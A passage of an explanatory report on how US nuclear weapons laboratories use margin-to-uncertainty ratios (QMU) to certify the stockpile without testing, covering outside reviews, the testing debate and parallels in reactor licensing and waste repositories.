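New detonators give the best ratio, but they may be expensive, and a new production run can introduce new defects. If the redesigned firing system varied by 15 volts instead of 10, the uncertainty would rise to 30 and the ratio would be only 1.7. Eardley and colleagues warn that a change made to increase a margin can also add uncertainty, especially when nobody can test the result. They noticed that the laboratories spent much more of their briefings on reducing uncertainties than on increasing margins, as if the two were separate problems.

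The experiment changes only what the engineers know about the weapon. It is worth paying for if some possible result would change the decision. If a manager would replace the detonators at any ratio below 2, the experiment is worth running because the result could fall on either side of 2. It would waste money if the manager intended to replace them anyway.

Leaving the detonators alone might be reasonable too. If all these figures are hard limits, every detonator will fire even at a ratio of 1.2. The weapon may also be due to retire next year.

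The real cases are less detailed because most of the information is secret. When the laboratories briefed Eardley and colleagues in 2004, most of the failure modes they had studied had ratios between 2 and 10, including the well-known cliff where a weak primary fails to drive the secondary. Managers could leave most of these alone, but the low end of the range is hard to interpret because the failure rate that a ratio of 2 implies depends on how the analysts defined M and U. The one unsatisfactory ratio that Eardley and colleagues report led to the design change that greatly improved one component and slightly worsened another.

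The W88 is the best public example of a ratio affecting a particular weapon. It is a Los Alamos warhead for submarine-launched missiles, designed to have a high yield for its weight. According to the National Academies, this left the primary with a small margin "under the best of circumstances". Los Alamos told the Academies that its QMU analysis of the primary had led to two design changes, which it expected to increase the margin. QMU should lead to changes like these, since a small margin is a good reason to increase it instead of only refining the uncertainty. But the evidence is the laboratory's own account, given before anyone could know how well the changes had worked, and the ratios before and after are not public.

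Los Alamos also credited QMU with allowing it to close a nine-year significant finding investigation, the formal inquiry that follows an anomaly in a weapon. Raboin writes that Livermore analysts are expected to include a QMU analysis in the report that closes such an inquiry. Scientists may never fully explain an odd crack, but they could close the inquiry by showing that the crack's largest plausible effect is small compared with the margin. The risk is that they have underestimated that effect because they don't understand the crack.

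Managers at Sandia told the National Academies that the shift from pass-or-fail criteria toward probabilities was forcing them to reexamine the basis of their component requirements. Engineers should check whether a requirement is sensible before paying to fix a component that falls short of it.

### Why the lowest ratio should not get all the money

Ratios also help managers choose among problems. Eardley and colleagues think this is one of QMU's main uses, because experts on nuclear weapons are few and take years to train. But they warn against using ratios directly to set budgets, for three reasons:

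- **Peer review needs duplication.** If only one group works on a topic, nobody is qualified to check its results. A budget that funds only the most urgent work would treat the second group as waste.
- **New problems appear.** Aging or a mistake in an old analysis can turn a safe item into a dangerous one, and the laboratories need people who can recognize this and respond.
- **Expertise disappears without work.** Even parts of the weapon with high ratios need some continuing effort, or nobody will be able to revise the ratios later.

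Suppose a component has a ratio of 8, so the laboratory stops funding work on it and its specialists leave. Ten years later, inspectors find corrosion. The official ratio is still 8, but nobody can say whether it is right. A high ratio depends partly on the people who calculated it, so it becomes less trustworthy after they leave.

This is somewhat at odds with Goodwin and Juzaitis's idea of "closure", in which a research effort can stop once it has brought its ratio to the required level. Eardley and colleagues would let the effort shrink but not end. They also want to protect some research unrelated to any current stockpile problem, and they advise caution in comparing ratios between different weapons.

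These warnings are sensible, but a laboratory could use them to defend almost any project, and complaints about unfocused spending helped to produce QMU. Eardley and colleagues don't say how large the protected baseline should be. A manager could at least label such spending as insurance instead of claiming that it will fix a low ratio.

### Reliability and confidence

Eardley and colleagues found that people used "reliability" and "confidence" interchangeably. Scientists may be able to calculate reliability. Confidence is what the Secretary of Energy and the President need from the laboratories, and Eardley and colleagues say it is "not a number like M/U". It also differs from a statistical confidence level, which analysts can calculate.

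A non-expert such as the President can't check a simulation of a primary and has to decide whether to believe the people who ran it. Confidence then depends on their record and on whether anyone competent has tried to prove them wrong. Eardley and colleagues imagine a member of Congress asking the experts, "Why should we believe what you say?" They regard uncertainty about whether to believe the experts as at least as important to a non-expert as physical uncertainty.

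They answered with a rough estimate that 24 of nearly 1,200 nuclear tests, or 2 percent, had surprised the people who planned them. They wanted any public statement about the stockpile's reliability to include such a figure, because the statement is only as believable as the experts behind it.

The estimate is rough. If a proper count found 12 or 48 surprises instead of 24, the rate would be 1 or 4 percent. The total number of tests is also uncertain, but the Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) gives 1,030 US test explosions, which would raise the rate only to 2.3 percent.

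A more serious limitation is that the estimate counts wrong predictions about yield, and experts can predict a yield correctly without understanding it. George Miller, a former director of Livermore (not the Miller who wrote Sandia's overview of QMU), gives an example in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025). From the 1960s onward, when designers applied their codes to test results, the tests appeared to violate the conservation of energy. The laboratories solved this "energy balance" problem only after testing had ended. Until then, designers produced working weapons by staying close to what they had tested and calibrating their codes to individual tests. The 2 percent therefore measures how often experts were wrong when they could keep correcting themselves with new tests. Their successors have better codes but can't run new tests to correct themselves.

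### From the design team to the President

The annual assessment is how the laboratories turn their analysis into confidence that officials can use. U.S. Code's *Title 50, §2525* requires the head of each laboratory and the commander of Strategic Command to assess every weapon type for which they are directly responsible. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers inspect and test weapons from the stockpile. According to Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director 'absolutely confident in the stockpile'* (2025), at least one of each type goes through the Pantex plant in Texas every year.
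2. The design and engineering teams analyze the results. At Livermore, Raboin lists six parts to this work, including aging, departures from the original design and gaps in knowledge. QMU belongs to only one of them, the management of performance risks.
3. Reviewers, including a red team, challenge the analysis. George Miller adds that the director of a design laboratory also gets an independent assessment from a team at the other one, which has done its own calculations.
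4. Each director signs a letter. Mason (2021), in *The state of the nuclear stockpile*, writes that the Los Alamos letter goes out each September to the secretaries of energy and defense and to the chair of the Nuclear Weapons Council.
5. Meanwhile, a separate panel advises the commander of Strategic Command, who reports to the Secretary of Defense. The National Academies describe its members as including retired weapon designers, production managers and senior officers.
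6. The two secretaries report to the President on the stockpile's safety and reliability and on whether the country needs a nuclear test. The President has until March 15 to send the letters to Congress with any comments.

Each director's letter takes Los Alamos National Laboratory nearly 14 months and more than 1,000 staff, according to its *Foundation of stockpile confidence*, so one year's assessment must begin before the last one ends. The underlying document is about 100 pages long and classified. The laboratory says the letter also covers the state of the factories and how ready the country is to test.

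George Miller points out that there may be several assessments but "there is only one set of data". Additional reviewers can catch a bad inference from the data, but they can't supply missing measurements.

The public sees only the conclusion. Sandia's director, Laura McGill, signed the laboratory's letter on September 22, 2025, after three independent teams had made their own assessments, and told Sandia Lab News that she was "absolutely confident in the stockpile". According to the Russian news agency TASS, the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, told a Senate committee in May 2026 that the laboratory leaders and the commander of Strategic Command had again certified the stockpile as reliable without explosive tests. None of these statements includes a margin, an uncertainty or a ratio. They express confidence in the sense that Eardley and colleagues meant, and outsiders have to take it largely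 on trust.

### The argument over testing again

GAO noted in 2026 that the testing moratorium depends on the continuing assessment that the country doesn't need explosive tests. If officials stopped trusting the annual assessment, the moratorium would lose its main technical justification.

At the end of October 2025, President Trump announced an order to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The stated reason was that others were testing, not doubt about US warheads (Michigan Public, *Trump says he wants to resume nuclear testing*, 2025). Days later, Wright said that the tests would involve "noncritical explosions" rather than nuclear blasts (Madhani, *Trump's nuclear weapons tests will involve 'noncritical explosions,' not atomic blasts*, 2025). In March 2026, the State Department's top arms control official declined to rule out full-scale underground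 tests (Navy Times, *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*, 2026). At his May hearing, Wright said he saw no technical need for a test but that the President might want one for other reasons.

A test for political reasons would therefore not mean that certification had failed, although many people might take it that way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* proposes that Congress require a finding of technical need before any explosive test, which would at least separate the technical case for testing from the political one.

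Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, makes the technical case against relying on certification in *The Case for Resumed Nuclear Testing* (September 2025). He compares stewardship to putting new aircraft into service without flight tests. He also argues that certification has become a "quasi-political exercise" at laboratories with "vested interests", and that testing would be cheaper.

George Miller replies that nuclear tests never certified a weapon in the way flight tests certify an aircraft. There were too few tests, and designers almost never tested a stockpiled weapon in anything like the way the military would use it. Every test involved compromises, sometimes extensive ones. Certification was always a judgment by experts who considered tests along with calculations, margins and other experiments. That judgment now has better support because designers can check one simulation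 approach against all the past tests of a broad class of warheads, often with little recalibration. No single approach yet reproduces the whole test record.

This is a strong reply to the aircraft comparison, but it doesn't show that the tests were dispensable. They told experts when their judgment was wrong. The value of a new test depends on what kind of error people fear. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that every warhead of some type shares a fatal flaw. If a test would certainly expose the flaw, a success reduces the chance to zero. If the test would expose only half of the possible flaws, because it covers one set of conditions and a modified device, a success reduces the chance to about 1 percent:

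0.01 / (0.98 + 0.01) ≈ 0.0101

A test would bring a real gain, but only for one type of warhead, and it would probably succeed whether or not the doubts were justified. George Miller considers the existing risk so small that a test would not reduce it substantially.

The cost argument looks weak. George Miller puts the 1985 testing budget at $548 million, or about $1.65 billion in today's money. That is half of NNSA's current budget for research, testing and engineering, which funds the work supporting the annual assessment. The Arms Control Association estimates that resuming contained underground testing would take at least 36 months.

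The charge of vested interests is harder to dismiss, because George Miller ran Livermore, helped develop the stewardship program and published the reply through the laboratory. But he told Congress in 1992 that further limits on testing would be imprudent, so he has changed his mind about a program he once thought very risky. The laboratories' interests also don't obviously favor a ban, since a return to testing would bring them work too.

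George Miller agrees with the critics that the laboratories could misjudge themselves, and he calls overconfidence their major risk. He thinks a few demonstration tests could make this worse, because they would probably succeed and make everyone more certain. A large program of difficult tests, with failures allowed, would correct the overconfidence, but he doesn't think the cost is justified. He recommends instead that Congress or the government require an extensive outside review with access to the classified data. He says the last such review was in 1999, before the laboratories began using QMU.

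## What outside reviewers found when they checked the laboratories' ratios

Four groups had reviewed QMU itself by 2009, long before George Miller called for an outside review in 2025, and at least two of them saw classified material. The four reached similar conclusions, but they were not fully independent of one another. GAO relied heavily on the two reviews before it, and five of the 17 committee members listed in the National Academies' *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009) had also worked on the JASON study. The three published reviews are based on documents, briefings and interviews, and none describes anyone recalculating a ratio from the underlying data.

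### The "Friendly Review" and JASON, 2003 to 2005

The first review was internal. In late 2003, NNSA headquarters asked its own Science Council for a quick, informal account of what people at the laboratories thought QMU was and how they planned to use it. The resulting March 2004 review became known as the Friendly Review.

According to a summary by Eardley and colleagues, the council considered QMU a major step in the right direction and expected it to help the laboratories anticipate failures and perhaps save money. But it found that most designers neither understood QMU well nor followed it, and that some were hostile to it. The laboratories weren't working together on QMU, and the council thought the method had exposed an "unfortunate" isolation of weapon designers from outside science.

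Laboratory managers disputed parts of this, telling Eardley and colleagues that they were committed to QMU and that the council had mistaken it for a form of statistical analysis, which there was too little test data to support. According to GAO, the council listed among QMU's core assumptions that analysts can use a weapon's margins and uncertainties to calculate the probability that it will work. The design laboratories don't attempt this calculation, so the council was partly criticizing them for failing to do something they hadn't attempted. Still, officials who hear that a weapon is reliable may well assume that someone has calculated that probability.

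NNSA reported the Friendly Review's findings only to the laboratories' senior managers. A senior NNSA official told GAO that the laboratory directors could implement the review's recommendations as they saw fit.

In the summer of 2004, NNSA asked the JASON group for a more thorough review. The agency wanted to know whether QMU was well defined and widely understood, whether the laboratories had a way to be sure they had listed enough failure modes, and whether designers who had never seen a nuclear test could use it to make sound decisions. The two design laboratories briefed the group extensively. Sandia gave no briefings, although some of its staff attended.

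In March 2005, Eardley and colleagues called QMU "highly promising" but unfinished. Their praise was mostly for what they expected it to become. Three months later, the study's chair told GAO that QMU, the method behind the ratios the group had seen, had not been mature enough for the group to assess its reliability or usefulness.

Eardley and colleagues listed several things that the laboratories and NNSA had to do within about a year. The most basic was to write a new, authoritative definition of QMU, because its meaning was still unclear two years after Goodwin and Juzaitis's paper. They also wanted the laboratories to use QMU throughout the annual assessment and to reduce the uncertainty in one of the main "knobs" in the weapon codes to less than about 5 percent. Some senior designers feared that simulations would come to drive QMU, while some younger ones expected an endless search for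 numerical answers to badly posed questions.

The group also raised the possibility that nuclear weapons are chaotic to some degree, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to large differences later, as in the weather. Nobody knew how large this effect might be. The test record couldn't settle the question because the United States had never fired a series of identical devices, and an odd result could have had an ordinary cause rather than chaos. If the effect is large, two practically identical warheads could perform differently, and part of U would remain however much the laboratories learned. Eardley and colleagues suggested making very small changes to a simulation's inputs to see whether they produce large changes in the output.

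### GAO's audit, 2006

A House subcommittee on strategic forces asked GAO to evaluate the method and NNSA's management of it. From August 2004 to December 2005, GAO's staff read plans, budgets and the earlier reviews, and interviewed officials at NNSA and all three laboratories.

Outside reviewers found that the two design laboratories disagreed about whether to calculate a ratio. Livermore officials showed them a single ratio for the W80 warhead, comparing the primary's yield with the amount needed to drive the secondary. The officials admitted that they had limited scientific support for the way they had combined the uncertainties. Los Alamos officials preferred not to calculate a single ratio for each gate of the W76, partly because they worried that the Defense Department would think QMU was more formal than it was. Livermore's approach at least gave reviewers a number to question, but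 Los Alamos was right about the risk, because a ratio of 2.5 looks just as precise when nobody can justify the uncertainty in it.

The design laboratories also said that Sandia didn't "do" QMU, because it could test its components hundreds of times and use ordinary statistics. Sandia officials replied that they couldn't afford enough tests of every component, and that they had to certify that the components would survive a nuclear explosion without being able to test them in one. They said they had long used their own version of QMU and that the other two laboratories had left them out. Sandia had the stronger argument, because some of its work also involves a condition that nobody can reproduce in a test, the same obstacle that led the design laboratories to QMU.

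GAO was harsher about NNSA's management. Under one plan, the laboratories were to finish QMU by 2010, but under another they would still be reducing the main uncertainties in 2014. The manager of the simulation program had only recently learned that some of the QMU milestones existed. NNSA had told Congress that QMU was 10 percent complete at the end of 2004, but nobody could explain how it had measured this. An official said the percentages were not very meaningful and that NNSA had produced them because the White House budget office wanted some targets expressed as percentages.

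NNSA replied that it had already implemented QMU effectively, that the design laboratories had a "common enough" agreement on it, and that the two dates referred to different goals. GAO acknowledged that the laboratories had put QMU to real use but stood by its five recommendations. These included a written description of the method that all three laboratories accepted and a requirement that they meet regularly. GAO also warned that working out how to combine the uncertainties might take too long, given that the stockpile was aging.

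### What the 2009 committee saw and concluded

Congress requested the National Academies review in the defense authorization act for 2007. The House Armed Services Committee was concerned about how the laboratories would use QMU to certify a proposed new warhead. NNSA endorsed the request and added a question about old test data.

This committee had the best access of the four groups. Its members visited all three laboratories in August and September 2007, saw material classified as secret restricted data, heard from managers, and held roundtable discussions with the designers. They examined the 2007 annual assessment in depth. They had to write in secure facilities, and NNSA officials checked the text before publication. Some of the evidence is in a classified annex, so outsiders can't fully check the committee's reasoning.

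The committee's main conclusion was that QMU is "sound and valuable". QMU organizes tools the laboratories already had and requires them to quantify uncertainties as well as margins. In the 2007 assessment, for example, the National Academies found that the laboratories had used QMU to develop uncertainty bands, where they had previously relied mainly on expert judgment. The committee recommended that the laboratories use QMU more, but it had serious criticisms of how they had implemented it.

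The main criticism was that, in the 2007 assessment, the laboratories had explicitly applied QMU only to the yield of each warhead's primary, which they assumed to be the most important measure, and not to safety, security or human error. A Sandia representative told the committee that the laboratory was "one percent QMU-ized" as of summer 2007, and a senior manager there said that quantifying uncertainty was still a goal rather than a reality.

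White House budget records suggest much more progress. They put the development of QMU at 55 percent in 2007, exactly on target, as in every year since 2004. The target for 2008 was 70 percent, and the actual result is recorded as "Complete", which may mean only that the laboratories met that year's target. The budget figures track the development of a method for the whole program, while Sandia's figure covers its application at one laboratory. Still, the budget records don't show how little of the work Sandia thought it had done.

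The National Academies also concluded that neither a few ratios nor a few probability distributions can convey everything an assessment needs. QMU can't become "a black box of mathematical formulas", because experts still have to make many of the judgments, particularly about uncertainty. The committee therefore treated keeping experienced designers as part of making QMU work. In comparing the laboratories, it also acknowledged that QMU might prove unsuitable for some gates.

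The committee also found that the laboratories were neglecting expertise they already had. Sandia's analysts, for instance, had years of experience with probabilistic risk assessment, which traces how combinations of events lead to accidents and estimates how often they would happen. The committee wanted a full assessment of this type for each basic weapon system. It also wanted the laboratories to consider probability of frequency, which would have distinguished a stockpile in which 10 percent of weapons fail from one with a 10 percent chance that every weapon fails.

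B. John Garrick, who had helped invent probability of frequency, was on the committee and wrote its appendix on the subject, so the recommendation partly reflects his own work. It is still a good recommendation, because risk assessment is designed for rare accidents with little data, and safety was one of the areas the laboratories had not yet covered.

### Different sigmas and different minimum yields

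The committee also compared how the three laboratories had done their calculations for the 2007 assessment. In the National Academies table, sigma means one standard deviation:

| Item | Sandia | Los Alamos | Livermore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum primary yield | Not applicable | Total yield above 80%, with a valid model | Total yield above 90%, with a valid model |
| Size of U | One sigma | Two sigma | One sigma |
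| How analysts determine U | Statistical observation | Various calculations, expert judgment or both | Various calculations, expert judgment or both |
| Result reported | K-factor | M/U | M/U |

The difference in sigma is enough to halve a ratio. Suppose a primary has a margin of 40 units and the combined standard deviation is 10:

- Livermore: M/U = 40/10 = 4
- Los Alamos: M/U = 40/(2 × 10) = 2

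The pass mark of 1 means different things at Livermore and Los Alamos. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a ratio of 1 implies about a 16 percent chance of failure at Livermore and about 2.3 percent at Los Alamos. Responsibility for the W80 had recently moved from Los Alamos to Livermore. Under the 2007 conventions, such a move could have doubled a warhead's reported ratio with no change to the warhead or the data.

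The definitions of minimum primary yield matter too. Each laboratory sets its threshold at the primary yield that produces a certain share of the total yield, presumably the total the designers intended. Suppose the total reaches 80 percent when the primary delivers 10 units and 90 percent when it delivers 11. The primary is expected to deliver 15, and the combined standard deviation is 1 (these numbers are invented). Then:

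- Los Alamos: M/U = (15 − 10)/2 = 2.5
- Livermore: M/U = (15 − 11)/1 = 4

Livermore's stricter threshold lowers its ratio, but its smaller U raises the ratio by more. An official who doubled the Los Alamos ratio to 5 to account for the sigmas would wrongly conclude that Los Alamos had the better warhead. To compare the ratios properly, the official would need to know both definitions and how steep the cliff is.

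The committee didn't object to the laboratories using different methods. It thought competition between methods could show which was best, but it had seen no organized attempt to compare them at any laboratory. It wanted common definitions, especially for figures the laboratories report to outsiders. The design laboratories had set up a joint group to work on this. NNSA and all three laboratories also told the committee that they were drafting guidance on QMU, but none had finished.

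### Comparing whole distributions instead of ratios

Raymond Orbach, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, had more fundamental concerns about how the design laboratories were using QMU. He spoke to the committee in October 2007 and February 2008, and laboratory officials responded at the second meeting. Citing these presentations, the National Academies discuss a proposal to calculate the full probability distributions for a gate and judge confidence directly from them, without necessarily calculating M or U.

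The idea is attractive because nobody has to decide where U ends, which is difficult if the errors have long tails. But the committee had five criticisms of the attempts to put it into practice:

1. Nobody had shown that the laboratories could do the calculations for a whole weapon with the computers they had.
2. The proposed measures, such as how much two distributions overlap, had no obvious relation to confidence that the weapon would pass the gate.
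3. People could easily read too much into the distributions and make harmful decisions as a result.
4. The shape of the output depends on the shapes that analysts assume for the inputs.
5. The width of the output depends on which inputs analysts vary and how widely they vary them.

The detonator example shows why the second criticism is serious. The firing system supplies 140 to 160 volts and the detonators need 95 to 105, so the ranges don't overlap and the worst case leaves 35 volts to spare. If the supply fell to between 106 and 126 volts, the ranges still wouldn't overlap, but the worst case would leave only 1 volt to spare. An analyst who measured only the overlap would see no change, while the ratio would fall from 3.3 to about 1.1.

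The fourth and fifth criticisms give less reason to keep the ratio, because analysts often calculate U from the same simulations. If they vary 4 independent inputs that each affect the result equally, then find 12 more like them and vary those too, the output's standard deviation doubles and the ratio halves. The ratio is therefore just as sensitive to the choice of inputs, but someone who sees only the ratio is less likely to notice this sensitivity.

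The committee concluded that every approach it had seen was flawed and that the laboratories should keep evaluating several, including ones based on distributions. Wallstrom's probabilistic version of QMU, published a few years later, avoids the problem with overlap but still depends on assumed distributions.

### How a better margin can hide a new failure

The National Academies warned that "blind application" of an incomplete QMU could make analysts more likely to miss a failure, or could hide it altogether. In their main example, designers could add plutonium to the primary to increase the margin in its yield, but this might reduce the margin in one-point safety, the protection against an accidental nuclear explosion.

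Here is how that might look, with invented numbers in arbitrary units:

| Gate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Primary yield | M = 4, U = 2, ratio 2 | M = 6, U = 2, ratio 3 |
| One-point safety | M = 6, U = 2, ratio 3 | M = 2, U = 2, ratio 1 |

The ratio for yield rises from 2 to 3, but the weapon's lowest ratio falls from 2 to 1 and now concerns the risk of an accident rather than a dud.

In 2007 the laboratories risked making this mistake because the annual assessment applied QMU to yield but not to safety. They had other ways to check one-point safety, and Los Alamos had done an abbreviated QMU analysis of it for one older bomb. The danger was that managers would set priorities using the published ratios, which covered only the yield side of the trade-off between yield and safety.

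### Certifying a new warhead without testing it

This problem was most pressing for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, the proposal that had prompted Congress to ask for the review. NNSA proposed a new type of warhead, based on tested designs, that would be easier to build and maintain, to avoid refurbishing existing warheads indefinitely. In 2007 it chose a design from Livermore and Sandia called the WR-1.

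The WR-1 was supposed to be easier to certify because it had more margin. During the Cold War, designers of missile warheads had to get as much yield as possible from a small, light package, so their warheads had smaller ratios than a heavy bomb such as the B83. NNSA relaxed this requirement for the WR-1, so its designers could start from tested designs and increase the primary's yield, although this would make the warhead heavier.

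Congress asked the National Academies whether QMU could support certification without a nuclear test. The Academies' committee answered that it could in principle, if the design was "close" enough to tested ones and the laboratories developed QMU further. New experiments without nuclear yield would have to fill any gaps. The committee preferred a design that fell between two successful tested designs to one outside the tested range, and it wanted ratios greater than "3 or so".

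The committee didn't say in that passage which definition of U it meant. Under Livermore's definition, a ratio of 3 puts the best estimate three standard deviations above the threshold, and the chance of failure is about 1 in 700 if the errors are normal. Under the Los Alamos definition, the same ratio puts the estimate six standard deviations above the threshold, and the chance falls to about 1 in a billion. A normal distribution shouldn't be trusted that far into the tail, but the gap shows how much a common definition would matter if an official had to apply the committee's standard.

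"Close" was even harder to define, and the laboratories had no accepted way to measure it. The committee suggested adapting statistical measures such as the Mahalanobis distance, which compares a difference with how much that feature normally varies. Suppose a new design differs from the tested average by 10 percent in a feature that varied by 20 percent among the tested designs, and by 5 percent in another that varied by only 1 percent. The first difference is half a standard deviation and the second is five, so the smaller change takes the design further from experience. (The full measure also accounts for features that vary together.)

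But the committee pointed out that direction matters, and a distance like this doesn't account for it. A large change away from a cliff may be safer than a small change toward it, and because a weapon has several cliffs, moving away from one can mean moving toward another. Experts would therefore still have to judge whether a design was close enough, and the committee suggested checking their definition of "close enough" against past warhead problems and the repairs that fixed them.

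The committee was also uneasy about the plan for certifying the WR-1. The plan included the minimum number of major experiments and assumed that they would succeed, so one unexpected failure could delay the project substantially. The committee suggested an experiment that the designers would expect to produce abnormal behavior. This is a good idea, because correctly predicting a failure is a harder test of a model than predicting only success. The committee also wanted stronger reviews by people outside the project, such as retired designers and perhaps British experts, who would use their own codes.

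Congress had already denied funding for the warhead in the 2008 budget and provided $15 million for a new program to improve certification, after a JASON study of the warhead found significant gaps in the process. The laboratories never built the warhead, so nobody found out whether they could have convinced outsiders that it was close enough.

### The follow-up letter on old test data

Judging closeness requires good records of the old tests. NNSA had asked separately whether the laboratories were making full use of them, and the committee answered in a letter of July 13, 2009. The letter was based on less evidence than the main report, drawn from a two-and-a-half-day visit to Los Alamos and one visit to Livermore by three members.

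The National Academies review (2009) was mostly positive. It found that scientists were carefully reanalyzing past tests relevant to the existing stockpile, and that the younger ones were enthusiastic about the work. They used the codes to calculate what the original instruments should have recorded, such as the current on an oscilloscope, and compared this with the actual recording. This is a fairer check of a code than comparing its output with an old interpretation of the measurement, and it makes the scientists learn how the instruments worked.

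The reanalysis had uncovered errors in the reported data, the original analysis and the computer models. The two design laboratories had also begun to disagree systematically about the yields of some past tests. They were converting measured amounts of fission products into numbers of fissions in different ways, and were working together to find out why. This matters for QMU because analysts check their codes against these yields. If a recorded yield is wrong, adjusting a code to match it can make the code worse.

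Some of the problems were ordinary lapses in record-keeping. Designers' notebooks were sometimes missing, and some data were still in individuals' safes. When someone found an error, the laboratories put a correction beside the original record, but they had no formal system for making sure every past and future user received it. The committee also saw no systematic plan for keeping backup copies at another site, and Livermore had not yet backed up all its archive against the loss of the whole laboratory.

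The records of early tests were the least complete, and the people who could fill the gaps were retiring. But these tests were more likely to include the failures that analysts need for QMU. An analyst who used only the well-documented later tests would see fewer surprises and might overestimate the weapons' margins.

One senior Los Alamos scientist was compiling a catalog of several hundred tests so that new designers could find the "near neighbors" of a given weapon. The committee praised this work and wanted more of it. It noted that a test can be a near neighbor because the device resembled the weapon or because the test revealed a sensitivity the weapon might share. The second kind is easy to overlook because the device may look different from the weapon.

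The committee also wanted scientists to publish their findings in peer-reviewed classified journals and managers to reward them for it. Otherwise, the next generation would inherit a well-organized database without the understanding needed to use it.

### What the laboratories did afterwards

GAO now lists all five of its recommendations as implemented. According to its records, NNSA issued a QMU policy with common definitions for the three laboratories, began discussing QMU with them at annual meetings and site visits, and linked their performance evaluations more closely to it. Strategic Command reviewed QMU in 2008, and JASON reviewed it again in 2009. These steps address the management complaints fairly directly, but they don't show whether the ratios became more accurate, which GAO had not tried to measure.

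Sandia's response is the best documented. In December 2007, during the committee's review, Diegert and colleagues published the laboratory's guide to QMU. Miller writes that over these years people at Sandia stopped regarding QMU as an issue for the design laboratories and came to see Sandia as an equal partner, applying QMU to the whole weapon throughout its life. The laboratory then introduced rules for documenting each analysis, and a red team challenged it to make the work more rigorous.

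The statistical methods changed too. Newcomer (2012), in *A New Approach to Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties*, reviewed the limitations of the K-factor and proposed tolerance intervals, the basis of Sandia's tolerance ratio. Sandia then published a handbook of statistical methods for QMU in November 2012. Miller presents the new approach as consistent with the National Academies' advice because, unlike a single K-factor, it separates variation from missing knowledge.

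This is an improvement on the "one percent" of 2007, but it is strongest for components that Sandia can test. In 2015, Miller still listed combining the results for several characteristics and studying how components interact as future goals, and recommended only one or two in-depth analyses a year.

The design laboratories' progress is harder to judge from outside because their ratios are classified. Congress asked a later committee to review the quality of science and engineering at all three laboratories. The committee found no problems that would prevent certification of the stockpile, according to *New report reviews science and engineering quality at national security laboratories* (2013). It called the laboratories' capabilities "healthy and vibrant" but warned of several issues that could erode them. The findings are reassuring about the people who calculate the ratios, on whom the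 2009 committee thought QMU depended, but they are only indirect evidence about the ratios themselves.

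## Where the method works outside nuclear weapons, and what it needs

Outsiders can't compare warheads' margin-to-uncertainty ratios with results because the ratios are secret. Engineers in other fields publish their margins, and some later learned whether those margins were real. Their work also shows where much of QMU came from.

### Safety factors, reactors and a waste repository

QMU is partly based on what Eardley and colleagues call "long-standing engineering practice". The simplest example is the safety factor, which is the strength of a part divided by the load it must bear. Similarly, a detonator that needs 100 volts and gets 150 has a safety factor of 1.5, which is also the usual figure for aircraft structures. The factor stays the same however uncertain those voltages are, unlike the ratio of margin to uncertainty. Engineers choose a safety factor because it has worked on similar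 designs. This is reasonable for a bridge that resembles thousands of others, but gives little guidance for a design that doesn't closely resemble earlier ones.

QMU's treatment of uncertainty came from Sandia's earlier studies of reactors and nuclear waste, and Pilch and colleagues call QMU "a customized form" of the methods used in those studies. NUREG-1150, a 1990 Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of five US power plants, estimated which sequences of breakdowns could melt the core, how often each might happen and how much radioactive material could escape.

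The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant holds waste from weapons production in a salt bed under New Mexico. The Environmental Protection Agency defined its threshold as two probabilities over 10,000 years: the chance that releases exceed a set limit must be below 1 in 10, and the chance that they exceed ten times that limit must be below 1 in 1,000. Nobody can test a repository for 10,000 years, so Sandia's analysts simulated it. In both the reactor and repository studies, they separated variation from lack of knowledge, as they later did in QMU.

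The main way waste could escape is through accidental drilling. Nobody knows how often people will drill in New Mexico in 5,000 years, so the agency told analysts to base the rate on drilling in the previous century. The repository's margin therefore depends on an assumption a regulator chose because no evidence could settle the question.

Pilch and colleagues see no clear reason why the analysis should differ in principle between a reactor, a repository and a warhead. But the analyses differ greatly in practice. Reactor analysts add up the risk from many accident sequences, while the weapons design laboratories check each gate separately and don't calculate a total.

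### How reactor licensing moved to best estimates

Reactor regulators also had to decide whether to replace pessimistic values with best estimates. They require analysts to study accidents such as a large pipe break that drains the cooling water. For that accident, analysts calculate the peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel. The US limit of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) is meant to keep the tubes from becoming too brittle.

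Under rules from 1974, analysts had to make prescribed pessimistic assumptions. For example, they added 20 percent to a standard estimate of the heat that fuel keeps producing after shutdown. A plant passed if the result was below the limit, but nobody could tell how far below it the real temperature would be. In 1988 the Commission began to accept realistic calculations too, provided that analysts quantified the uncertainty. Its method for doing this, code scaling, applicability and uncertainty (CSAU), has roughly three parts:

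1. Choose a plant and an accident, and ask experts to rank the physical processes by how much they affect the peak temperature.
2. Check that the simulation code can represent the important processes, and compare it with experiments. The test rigs are usually much smaller than a reactor, so analysts must also judge whether the code's errors would be the same at full size.
3. Vary the important inputs, combine the effects with the errors from step 2, and compare the upper end of the result with the limit.

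Many later analyses use a statistical shortcut for step 3. If analysts draw every uncertain input at random and run the code n times, the chance that at least one run falls in the worst 5 percent of possible results is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 59 runs, the chance that at least one temperature exceeds the 95th percentile of possible results is just over 95 percent. The highest of the 59 temperatures is therefore an upper bound on 95 percent of the possible results, with 95 percent confidence. This holds for any number of inputs and any shape of distribution, but it covers only the uncertainty that analysts include in the runs.

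Suppose the pessimistic calculation gives 2,150°F, while the realistic one gives a best estimate of 1,500°F and an upper bound of 1,850°F (these numbers are invented). The best estimate is 700 degrees below the 2,200°F limit and the uncertainty is 350 degrees, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. The operator can now show 350 degrees to spare instead of 50, and may ask to run the reactor at higher power. Companies have widely used CSAU to support such requests and new designs.

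The reactor is no safer than before. The old assumptions gave some protection against errors that nobody had noticed, and an operator who uses the newly visible margin to raise the power gives up part of that protection. The change is still an improvement because a regulator can now see the uncertainty and question it, but it makes step 2 much more important.

### A hypersonic engine and a Mars lander

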